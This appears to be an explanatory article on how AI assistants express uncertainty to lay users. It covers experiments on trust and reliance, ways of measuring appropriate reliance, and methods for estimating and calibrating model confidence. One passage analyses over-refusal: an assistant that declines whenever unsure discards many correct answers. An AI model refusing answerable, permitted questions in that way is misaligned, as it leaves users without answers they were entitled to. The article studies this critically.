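# Communicating an AI assistant's uncertainty to lay users: formats, decisions and trust

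## What it means to communicate an AI system's uncertainty

An AI assistant communicates its uncertainty when it gives the user some sign of how likely its answer is to be correct. The sign can be a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", a percentage, a highlighted passage, a list of alternative answers or a refusal to answer. It matters most to lay users, people without professional training in the field they ask about, because they often cannot spot a mistake themselves. Many of them want such a sign. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. They found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, 77% about a legal one and 72% about a financial one. Four in five had encountered at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

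Statistical offices, climate scientists and intelligence agencies had to report what they did not know long before chatbots existed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) breaks that task down into who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. AI assistants complicate the "who", since the same software can produce the answer, the estimate of its reliability and the wording of both.

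### From the estimate to the decision

Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether a dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, is safe. The chatbot says it is, and that answer has a 70% chance of being right. A wrong answer could be far off. Treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice a day, but in an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed some participants an equally fluent chatbot answer that put the starting dose at 500 mg. There are four steps between the 70% chance and the person's action: the system estimates its confidence, the system expresses that estimate, the person interprets the expression, and the person acts. Information can be lost at each step.

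The system first needs a confidence estimate, a number for how likely its answer is to be correct. There are several ways to get one, and all of them can be wrong, for example by giving 95% when the correct figure is 70%. The number can also measure the wrong thing. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that one readily available figure is the probability that the model would generate that particular output, whereas a user wants to know whether the output is true.

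A model's internal confidence can help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but users benefit only if that confidence is communicated to them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal confidence of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all far weaker than the systems of late 2026) with the confidence of people who read only the models' ordinary explanations. When one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the usable information about the models' errors was therefore lost in their explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right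 answers from wrong ones.

If the chatbot displays "70% confident" under its reply about labetalol, the person still has to work out what that means. In March 2025 Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young chatbot users and showed them answers with labels of this kind. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. Several switched between interpretations during their interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but the differences matter because someone who thinks 70% of the text is accurate may well accept the number of milligrams and doubt the sentence after it.

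Finally, the person decides whether to take the dose, check the leaflet in the box, ring a pharmacist or do nothing. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *U-Lens*, a study of how people handle doubtful passages in long chatbot answers, that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it". If the answer is right with probability *p*, a wrong answer does harm *L*, and a check that would catch the error takes effort *c*, then the check is worthwhile whenever (1 − *p*) × *L* is larger than *c*. At 70% confidence, the harm has to exceed about three times the effort of checking. At 99%, it has to exceed a hundred times the effort. The harm from a fivefold overdose is probably more than a hundred times the effort of a five-minute phone call, so the person should ring the pharmacist at almost any confidence the system could honestly claim. Hardly anyone should bother to check an answer about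 watering a houseplant. Confidence estimates are most useful for questions between these extremes, where checking takes enough effort that people need to choose what to check.

Lay users can also do only so much with expressed doubt on their own. Steyvers and colleagues used their data to simulate explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Readers became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers to the same questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. To get much of the benefit of expressed doubt, lay users therefore need to consult a source or a person who knows better.

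### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, using the example of a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

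The same holds in the other direction. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about drug doses and gets seven right. The table shows three ways it might attach confidence to those answers. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination. This is the comparison of random pairs described above, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

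| How the assistant assigns confidence | On the seven right answers | On the three wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number for everything | 70% on all | 70% on all | Yes | 0.50 |
| Well sorted but far too high | 95% on all | 90% on all | No | 1.00 |
| Honest and partly sorted | 80% on four, 60% on three | 80% on one, 60% on two | Yes | 0.62 |

An assistant that attaches the same number to every answer gives the person asking about labetalol the same mild warning whether the dose is right or dangerous. The well-sorted assistant gives every wrong answer a lower number than every right one, but a user has to see many answers before learning that "90%" from this system signals a wrong answer. Somebody who asks only one question will take 90% to mean that the answer is safe to act on. The calibrated, partly sorted assistant is the realistic case. Four out of five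 of its answers at 80% are right, as are three out of five at 60%, so its percentages are accurate, but a wrong dose can still appear among the answers marked 80%.

### A wrong answer and an unlucky outcome

The uncertainty discussed so far, about whether the system has its facts right, is epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and would remain even for a perfectly informed adviser. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the first as what we "don't know" and the second as what we "can't know".

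Uncertainty about a diagnosis comes mostly from a lack of knowledge. A person with a rash either has shingles or does not, and a laboratory test could settle it. Whether a share will cost more in a year is largely a matter of chance, and even the best analyst might put the probability of a rise at 55%. An assistant that gives this figure has made no error if the price then falls. The assistant could also be 95% sure that the probability is about 55%, in which case it has two numbers to report, one for how likely the rise is and one for how confident it is in that estimate.

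"There is a 70% chance that this dose is safe" could mean that the assistant may have the dose wrong, or that the dose is correct but three in ten patients have a bad reaction anyway. Checking the leaflet resolves only the first uncertainty. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) examined two years of *New York Times* articles and reported a series of experiments. It found that people tend to use "I am 90% sure" for gaps in knowledge and "there is a 90% chance" for randomness, and that listeners infer from the phrasing which kind of uncertainty the speaker was reasoning about. So an assistant's choice between the two phrasings affects how users interpret its uncertainty, whether or not its designers intended it.

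The kind of uncertainty people perceive also affects how they respond to it. According to *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, investors who attribute market uncertainty to missing knowledge are more likely to seek expert advice, while those who attribute it to chance are more likely to diversify. Graphs of absolute share prices made the market seem more knowable and increased what people would pay for financial advice, whereas graphs of the change from one period to the next encouraged diversification. An assistant that presents chance as missing knowledge could therefore lead someone to pay for expert advice that cannot help. The opposite mistake could convince a patient that asking a pharmacist is pointless.

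What counts as chance depends on what the analysis includes, though. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until somebody measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it will land. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in chatbots and similar systems, goes further and argues that separating chance from lack of knowledge does not help in developing these systems, because a conversation runs over many turns. The distinction still seems worth keeping for lay users in a practical form, which is whether finding out more would change the answer.

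### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system is dependable, or their willingness to use it, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is an action and that it has causes other than trust, such as wanting to save time. Someone may distrust a chatbot's medical advice and follow it anyway because their doctor's surgery is closed until Monday.

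Trust can also rise without any visible change in behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, differences that were not statistically significant. Anyone who saw only the trust ratings would therefore have overestimated the AI's influence. One reason may be that the AI and human advisers who named a sum suggested nearly the same one, so trusting the AI more would have made little difference to how much people gave.

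Reliance can be called good or bad when a decision has a correct answer, as a dose does and a donation does not. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, as when the patient starts on 500 mg because the chatbot approved it. Underreliance is rejecting the system when it is right, as when the patient doesn't take a properly prescribed drug. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) warns that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will make mostly correct decisions, but that this is compliance and gives no protection when the system is wrong.

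### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from judge–advisor experiments, in which the participant acts as the judge and the AI system as the advisor. In the fuller version, the participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researcher knows the correct answer and varies how the advice expresses doubt. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which collected a first answer in this way.

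A participant who agrees with the system may have followed it or may have thought the same all along, and only their first answer can distinguish the two. But asking for a first answer makes the study less realistic, since the person asking about labetalol asked because they had no answer. Kim and colleagues left it out for this reason when they gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. They compared how often people agreed with the system when it expressed doubt and when it did not. Agreement is an indirect measure for any single person, but a difference between randomly assigned groups still shows that the wording changed behaviour. First-person hedges lowered agreement, raised accuracy, and reduced overreliance without eliminating it.

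Two features of this experiment recur elsewhere and affect how far the results generalize. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, which isolates the effect of the words but does not test a system that hedges more often when it is wrong. They also made half of the system's answers wrong. Suppose a hedge leads people to reject ten more answers in every hundred, regardless of whether those answers are right. On yes-or-no questions with half the advice wrong, overall accuracy stays the same because five new mistakes cancel five new corrections. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same caution leads to about nine fewer correct decisions per hundred. An experiment on an unreliable system can therefore make general wariness look much better than it would be with a reliable one.

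### Too little doubt and too much

An assistant that never shows doubt misleads people. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers of the default explanations generally believed the models to be more accurate than they were. Trust also falls somewhat more when a confident answer turns out to be wrong. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer and then revealed whether it was correct. Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell by 0.57 points on a five-point scale after a high-confidence label and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. That difference is small compared with the average drop of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong, whatever the label.

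If an assistant declines whenever it is unsure, but its confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, it will withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71, a measure of that separation. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers, or 39 out of every 75. This loss, which they call the "utility tax", is still around 28% at an AUC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only from about 0.95. The published results they collected for factual questions, from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85, so an assistant with similar scores would have to decline enough answerable questions to drive users away.

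Yona and colleagues propose that a system give its answer and state its doubt. In their view, a hedged error is a hypothesis for the user to consider, and the user keeps the correct answers that a refusal would have withheld. This is surely better than silence in many cases, but the user must now decide whether to trust each hedged answer, and may reject correct ones. If the system cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones very well, it will hedge on many correct answers, and a patient told that the chatbot is "not sure" about an ordinary dose of labetalol may decide not to take it.

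## How experiments measure whether a format helps

A hedge helps a patient who was about to take the wrong dose but harms one who was about to take the right one. Whether a format appears to do more good than harm can depend on which outcomes researchers measure. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured almost every commonly used outcome, and their results show how much these outcomes can diverge.

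The researchers gave 192 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, shown to one group as a single score for the whole answer, to another as a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and to the third as red shading on individual words. The researchers recorded participants' final answers, time, link clicks and web searches. They also asked participants how confident they were in the AI's answer and in their own, and how much they trusted the system.

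Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but accuracy stayed at about 65%. The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it searched the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34% and were less confident in their own answers. The single score also lowered this confidence. None of the formats significantly affected accuracy, time or trust. The same experiment could therefore support a claim that uncertainty displays make people more compliant, less diligent or more modest, or that they have no effect, depending on the outcome chosen.

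### Why agreement and trust are not enough

Agreement, the share of the AI's answers that a user follows, is easy to count, but it does not depend on whether those answers are right. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a user who follows it on seven, so agreement is 70%. If the user follows the seven right answers and rejects the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the user follows all three wrong answers and rejects three right ones, only four are correct.

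Trust is also an imperfect measure of whether a format helps. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its right answers, but they were also more likely to give up their own right answers for its wrong ones. A format that raises trust could easily increase both kinds of switching. Questionnaires also don't reliably show how people behave. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (*r* = 0.43), which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

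Checking sources takes effort, and it is most useful when the AI's answer is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues found some sign that people shown the single score checked more in those cases. They reported searching the internet on about 40% of questions when the AI was right and 51% when it was wrong. Checking doesn't guarantee a correct decision, though. One participant who reported verifying carefully and being very confident got half the questions wrong. Response time is even harder to interpret, since a slow answer can mean careful thought or a confusing display.

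### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Accuracy is closer to what matters, but, as the earlier arithmetic about hedges showed, it depends heavily on how often the AI in the experiment was right. If *p* is the AI's own accuracy, then:

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

In a hypothetical experiment, one format shows the AI's answer with no warning, and people decide correctly 90% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong. A second format adds a stern warning to every answer. This leads people to reject more answers, both right and wrong, so the figures become 75% and 60%.

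| AI's own accuracy (*p*) | Accuracy with no warning | Accuracy with a stern warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 87% | 74.3% |

The warning raises the share of correct decisions by 30 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 15 when the AI is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. At *p* = 50% the warning looks like a clear success, but at 95% it leads to nearly 13 fewer correct decisions per hundred, even though people respond to it in the same way.

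Real results can reverse in the same way. In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants without any uncertainty display were correct 82% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong. With shaded words, the figures were 88% and 42%. The AI was right on four of the eight questions, so the shading looks slightly worse overall, at about 65% against 67%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the shading would be better, at about 86% against 81%. These figures are rough because the experiment found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the formats. People may also behave differently with a better system. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people soon relied too much on high-performing automation and too little on poor automation.

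Fixing *p* at 50% helps researchers learn more about how people handle errors. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, about two-thirds of participants would see no errors in eight questions. Schemmer and colleagues had a classifier that was right 86% of the time, but deliberately chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. This is sensible as long as researchers report the two accuracies separately, so that readers can recalculate the total for a more realistic *p*.

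People can score higher on appropriate reliance by following the AI more often, without getting better at telling when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

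### When one mistake costs more than the other

An accuracy score gives the same weight to a needless trip to a clinic and a missed emergency. Let *C* be the loss from acting needlessly, *L* the loss from failing to act when action was needed, and *q* the probability that action is needed. The average loss is (1 − *q*) × *C* from acting and *q* × *L* from waiting, so a person should act when *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). The same rule applies to phoning a pharmacist about a dose, if *L* is the harm from a wrong dose minus the effort of the call.

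Suppose somebody has a swollen, painful calf after a long flight and asks an assistant whether to go to urgent care tonight. The most likely cause is a strained muscle, but the assistant estimates a 10% chance of a blood clot. A needless visit costs $300, counting the lost evening, and the person would value the harm from a missed clot at $30,000. The threshold probability for going is 300/30,300, or about 1%, so the person should go.

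Of a hundred people in this position, about ninety have only a strain and ten have a clot. If all of them go in, the needless visits cost $27,000, whereas if they all stay at home, the missed clots cost $300,000. Yet an experiment that scored each decision by whether the person turned out to have a clot would count staying at home as correct 90% of the time and going in as correct 10% of the time.

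The example also shows that an assistant can report the wrong probability for a decision. The person needs to know the probability of a clot. "I'm 90% sure it's a strain" doesn't provide it, because the remaining 10% also includes harmless causes.

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to scoring by outcome, which is that a good decision can turn out badly by chance. A doctor looking at a photograph may correctly conclude that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient may have psoriasis. An accuracy score would count the decision as a mistake, even though the doctor made the best use of the information available. Hullman and colleagues recommend judging decisions by their expected loss, given what the person could have known. Experiments can approximate this by making some mistakes cost participants more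 than others. Schemmer and colleagues instead paid 12 cents for every correct answer, so the two kinds of mistake cost the same.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Final accuracy also gives the AI credit for answers that people would have reached without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculate two rates:

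- **Relative AI reliance:** of the questions that the person first got wrong and the AI got right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the questions that the person first got right and the AI got wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

In their hotel-review experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. When the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the rates were 39% and 69%. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. So the highlighting reduced underreliance without a detectable increase in overreliance, which an agreement rate could not have shown. However, people got only about 55% of the reviews right unaided, so they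 had little knowledge to help them catch the AI's errors.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. This becomes very hard when the AI is good. Suppose someone gets 60% of questions right unaided, regardless of whether the AI is right, and has a relative self-reliance of 70%. If the AI is right half the time, a hundred questions include 30 that only the person gets right and 20 that only the AI gets right. The person will keep their correct answer on 21 of the 30, which is enough to beat the AI even if they never switch to its answer on the other 20. If the AI is right 95% of the time, only the person is right on 3 questions and only the AI on 38, and the person has to switch on about 95% of those 38 to beat it. For choosing a format, it is usually more useful to compare people who have the format with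 people who use the same AI without it.

These rates leave out every question on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. Someone who already believes that 500 mg is a normal starting dose of labetalol, and then hears it from a chatbot, is not counted, even though a good warning might have changed their answer. An older definition counts this as overreliance because the final answer matches wrong advice, so two studies can report different amounts of overreliance for identical behaviour. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 16 reported final accuracy.

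Campagner et al. (2026) list many of the competing formulas. One, for questions with numerical answers, divides the change in a person's answer by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who expects a legal bill of £300, hears £500 from an assistant and settles on £400 has moved halfway. This measures how much the advice influenced them, and would be the same whether the true figure was £500 or £300.

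Schoeffer and colleagues offer a refinement that doesn't require participants to give a first answer. For yes-or-no questions, they calculate how often people followed right and wrong advice from the AI's accuracy, how often people agreed with it, and the accuracy of people's final answers. They then score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, according to where final accuracy falls between the worst and best possible at that rate of agreement. They applied this to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People followed it on 86% of questions and got 61.5% right. Rejecting the same number of answers at random would have given about 62%.

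The refinement also shows how two formats can produce the same gain in different ways. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow half of its answers at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One format could raise their accuracy to 60% by getting them to follow only 30% of the answers, all of them right. Another could also raise it to 60% by getting them to follow 90% of the answers, even if all the answers they rejected were right and they caught none of the AI's errors.

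Small experiments can also give misleading results by chance. If an AI is right on seven of ten questions and a user rejects three of its answers at random, the user has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

A format may fail because it contains no useful information or because people use the information badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these explanations by comparing real people with an ideal user, who sees the same information and knows how often it accompanies a right answer. When the person's first answer differs from the AI's, the ideal user picks the one more likely to be right.

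In an invented example, a person and an AI assistant answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60 and are right on 54 of those. They disagree on the other 40, and the assistant shows "high confidence" on 20 of these and "low confidence" on the other 20. The assistant is right on 18 of the 20 high-confidence questions but only 8 of the 20 low-confidence ones, where the person's own answer is more likely to be right.

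| How the person settles the 40 disagreements | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 68 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Ideal user: follows the AI only at high confidence | 84 |
| Best possible result when following the AI on 30 of the 40 | 82 |
| Actual user: follows the AI on 15 at high confidence and 15 at low confidence | 77 |

The actual user gets seven fewer answers right than the ideal user. Two of these are lost by following the AI too often, on 30 disagreements instead of 20. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other five are lost by following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the ideal user's gain over the better of two fixed strategies, always following the AI or never following it. Here that gain is four answers. The actual user would have done better by always following the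 AI.

The two losses need different remedies. A general reminder that the AI makes mistakes might reduce how often people follow it, but would not help them choose which answers to reject. For that, they need to notice and use a signal with good discrimination. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. They found that most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. People also followed the AI more than an ideal user would have, but this added very little to the loss. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations failed to help.

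The comparison can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal user gained almost nothing from having a human's answer as well. Hullman and colleagues use the same idea to value information before anyone tests it on people. They calculate how much better the ideal user does with the information than without it.

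The ideal user is a demanding standard, since nobody asking about a swollen calf knows how often each kind of answer is right. Guo and colleagues also assume that the user chooses between two answers, but some people settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. Users may also have information that the AI lacks, such as another medicine they take. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability can then be perfectly calibrated given the model's information and still lead the person to a worse decision than they would have made using their own.

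### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments recruit people online and pay them a small amount. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay people or crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks). Using such participants is less of a problem here than in research on doctors or judges, because the aim is to study lay users, but crowdworkers are still an unusual sample of lay users. Villavicencio and colleagues required a degree and experience with chatbots, and excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. Many participants said they already knew that chatbots make things up, so they may have learned less from an uncertainty display than the general public would.

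The stakes in these studies are also hypothetical, since no participant takes the drug or loses the money. Participants may accept the AI's answer because they want to finish quickly, a motive that a worried patient doesn't share. The patient may check the answer far more, or may be too frightened to weigh a percentage at all, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results.

Most experiments last a single session. The medical experiment took an average of 24 minutes, and the hotel-review experiment gave people no feedback on its 16 main questions. Participants therefore had little chance to learn how reliable a system's "90%" was, or to become so used to a warning that they stopped reading it. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. A format that helps at first could plausibly stop helping after weeks of use.

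Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's can change their behaviour too. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may stick to an answer they have already given, which could explain why so few of their participants switched to the AI's right answers. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who had answered first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal than people who saw its recommendation straight away. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore understate overreliance among users who go to a chatbot with no answer in mind.

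Fixed answers ensure that everyone in a group sees the same mistakes, which makes the comparison between formats fair. But participants cannot describe their own symptoms or ask a follow-up question, and in seven of the 22 reviewed studies, no working AI produced the advice. The mistakes also become outdated quickly. Some of GPT-4o-mini's answers contained broken links, which alerted participants to possible errors. A stronger system makes fewer mistakes and may leave fewer such clues, so people could be less accurate when the AI is wrong than these experiments suggest.

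## Where the model's confidence estimate comes from

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers prepared the answers in advance, and in some they also decided where to express uncertainty. A working assistant needs a new confidence estimate for every question. Developers have three main ways to get one from a language model. They can read the probabilities of the words it generates, ask it to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

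### The probabilities of the generated words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually one of the most likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the token probabilities. But companies often withhold these probabilities from outside developers, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

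The method works best when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, where the software can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In ordinary text, the product shrinks with every token. If a sentence has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 95%, the whole sentence gets about 8%. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. "100 mg", "100 milligrams" and "one hundred milligrams" might get 30% each, so each looks unlikely even though the model puts 90% on that dose. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that training on human feedback often skews the probabilities.

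Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that working has often settled the answer by the time the model states it. The last token can therefore have a high probability even if the earlier steps were shaky. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a way to measure uncertainty across the whole chain of reasoning.

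### Asking for a number

A developer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* reports that some prompts produce well-calibrated numbers, but reliability depends strongly on the wording. The number is also generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

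Some models report nearly the same confidence every time. When Kumaran tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on a hard multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro, it gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions. Typical confidence also varies between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which texts a teenager wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an average confidence of 88 and GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 62, but neither tended to report higher confidence when it was right. Claude Fable 5 did, but only very slightly (*r* = 0.12). Someone who asks two assistants the same question and believes the more confident one may therefore just be choosing the model that usually reports higher confidence.

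Asking a model for its confidence after it has worked through a problem, rather than before, does not always improve the estimate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less well calibrated on logic questions after working through them.

### Comparing repeated answers

Because the software picks tokens partly at random, a model can answer the same question differently each time. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use this variation to estimate the model's confidence. They take the model's answer, generate 20 more, and have a second model check which of the 20 contradict it. The confidence estimate is 1 minus the share that contradict it. If six of the 20 give a different starting dose of labetalol, the model's estimated confidence in its original dose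 is 70%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a measure based on repeated answers was the most robust of the signals it tested. It is also expensive, because the developer pays for 20 extra answers and 20 comparisons, and the user may have to wait for them. Even then the result is coarse, since a sample of 20 could easily show anything from 50% to 90% agreement when the long-run rate is 70%.

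A more serious weakness is that agreement measures only consistency, and consistent answers can be wrong. If the model has thoroughly learned a wrong dose, all 21 answers will give that dose and the confidence estimate will be 100%.

### Answers with many claims

An answer about labetalol might give the dose, how often to take it, several side effects and who should avoid it. A single confidence score cannot show which of these is doubtful, so researchers split the answer into separate claims and estimate confidence in each. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) checks each claim against 20 further answers, so an answer with 15 claims requires 300 checks.

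The estimate then depends on how the method treats answers that don't mention a claim. Suppose the original answer includes a correct warning about asthma, and none of the 20 others mentions asthma. Liu and colleagues count the answers that support a claim, so the warning would score 50% at most. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses a formula that subtracts only contradictions, so the warning would score 100%.

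Good estimates for single claims aren't enough to estimate confidence in the whole answer, which also depends on whether the errors are related. If an answer has ten claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% if the errors are independent. It could be as high as 95% if the errors all occur together, for instance because the model has confused one drug with another. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists dependence between claims as a problem for future work.

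### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers:

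| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 20 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 0.20 × 10 = 2 |
| 70–89% | 30 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 84% | 12 points | 0.50 × 12 = 6 |

The ECE is 8 percentage points, or 0.08. An error of this size matters because wrong answers in the top bin are the most likely to hurt somebody. A confidence of 96% there implies one wrong answer in 25, but the actual rate is four in 25.

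The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all 100 answers went into one bin, average confidence would be 84% and accuracy 80%, so the ECE would fall to 4 points, because underconfidence in the low bins would partly cancel overconfidence in the high ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score, which doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time will score 0.1875 on average.

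### Recalibration on past answers

A developer can use a table like the one above to correct the model's estimates. When the model gives 96%, the assistant displays 84%, and when it gives 60%, the assistant displays 70%. A common alternative, temperature scaling, adjusts every estimate with a single number, *T*, fitted to past answers. With two possible answers, it divides the logarithm of the odds by *T*. If *T* is 2, then 96% becomes 83%, 80% becomes 67% and 60% becomes 55%. This would roughly fix the top bin in the example but make the other two worse, so the method suits a model that is overconfident throughout.

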